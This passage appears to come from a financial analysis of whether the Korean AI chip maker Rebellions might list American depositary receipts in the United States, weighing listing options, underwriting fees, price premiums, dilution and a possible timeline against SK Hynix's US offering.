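Rebellions could skip Korea and list only in the United States. Korean companies can do this with ADRs backed by shares that don't trade at home, as the game developer Gravity did on Nasdaq in 2005. Rebellions would avoid the Korea Exchange's review and a price gap between two markets, and could sell to investors who already own shares in other AI chip companies. But it would have to meet all the SEC's requirements before its first public trade, and it would give up the market where it is best known. A US-only listing would also be awkward for a company that the Korean state has backed as a national champion.

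Listing only in Korea would be cheaper than also listing in the United States, and Rebellions could still sell shares to some US investors. In large Korean offerings, underwriters often sell shares to big US institutions under an exemption from SEC registration, and JP Morgan could do this for Rebellions. These sales would reach pension funds and asset managers but not individual investors or funds that can buy only US-listed securities.

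A Level 1 program, in which ADRs trade over the counter, would let Rebellions test US demand before paying for a full listing. Citibank's *The Role of the Depositary Bank* describes this type of program as the most cost-effective way for a foreign company to have its equity traded in the United States. But over-the-counter ADRs often trade thinly, so the program would do little to raise Rebellions' profile.

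### What a US listing would add and cost

SK Hynix wanted its US listing to widen its investor base and correct what it saw as undervaluation, according to the Asia Business Daily's *[SK hynix ADR Boost] U.S. Listing*. Undervaluation is a weaker reason for Rebellions. Fortune links the "Korea discount", the low valuation of many Korean companies, to the way family-controlled conglomerates treat their shareholders. Rebellions isn't a family-controlled conglomerate, and its private valuation is already high at 106 times revenue.

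A US listing would give Rebellions a second place to raise money if the Korean market were weak. If the company paid American engineers partly in stock, the listing would also make their shares easy to sell. Potential American customers such as Meta, which Rebellions is courting, might find the company easier to assess if it filed accounts with the SEC.

Rebellions would pay its underwriters a much larger share of the money raised than SK Hynix, which paid $257.5 million, or less than 1 percent. Banks often charge about 7 percent on smaller US offerings. At that rate, Rebellions would pay $14 million to sell $200 million of ADRs. That is 21 billion won at 1,500 won per dollar, or about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue. Lawyers, auditors and yearly compliance would cost several million dollars more.

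US investors would have to pay about 7.5 percent more than the Korean price for Rebellions to receive that full price after the underwriters' fee. The true break-even premium is lower because Rebellions would save some fees by not selling the same shares in Korea. SK Hynix got a premium of only 3 percent, even though its offering was heavily oversubscribed. The larger premiums came later and went to investors who sold their American depositary receipts, not to the company. If Rebellions were worth 3.78 trillion won after its Korean offering, selling another $200 million of shares at the same price would dilute existing holders by about 7 percent.

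Trading could also shift from Seoul to New York. The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC ADR Did Not Harm Domestic Liquidity* argues that TSMC's US listing did not draw trading away from Taiwan. But TSMC is large enough to support active trading in two markets, and Rebellions may not be.

A Level 2 listing would avoid the dilution and the underwriters' fee, but Rebellions would still have to pay for SEC reporting. That cost seems hard to justify unless the company wants the option of raising money in the United States later. Rebellions would be better able to decide after a year of trading in Korea, when investors had seen its Rebel100 sales and the company knew how many of its shareholders were foreign.

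### What Rebellions has committed to

Rebellions has not committed to listing in the United States. By early December 2026 it had not announced an exchange, a depositary bank, an amount or a date. Its adviser JP Morgan recently helped to lead SK Hynix's US offering, but the bank's announced role is in Rebellions' Korean listing.

If Rebellions listed in Korea on 30 June 2027 and submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC that day, its ADRs could begin trading in mid-October at SK Hynix's pace. Waiting for audited 2027 results would push the US listing into spring 2028 or later. The SEC lets companies submit their first draft confidentially, so preparations could begin well before the public heard of them. SK Hynix disclosed its draft in a Korean regulatory filing the day after submitting it, and a similar filing from Rebellions after its Korean listing would be the first firm sign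 that it meant to go ahead.
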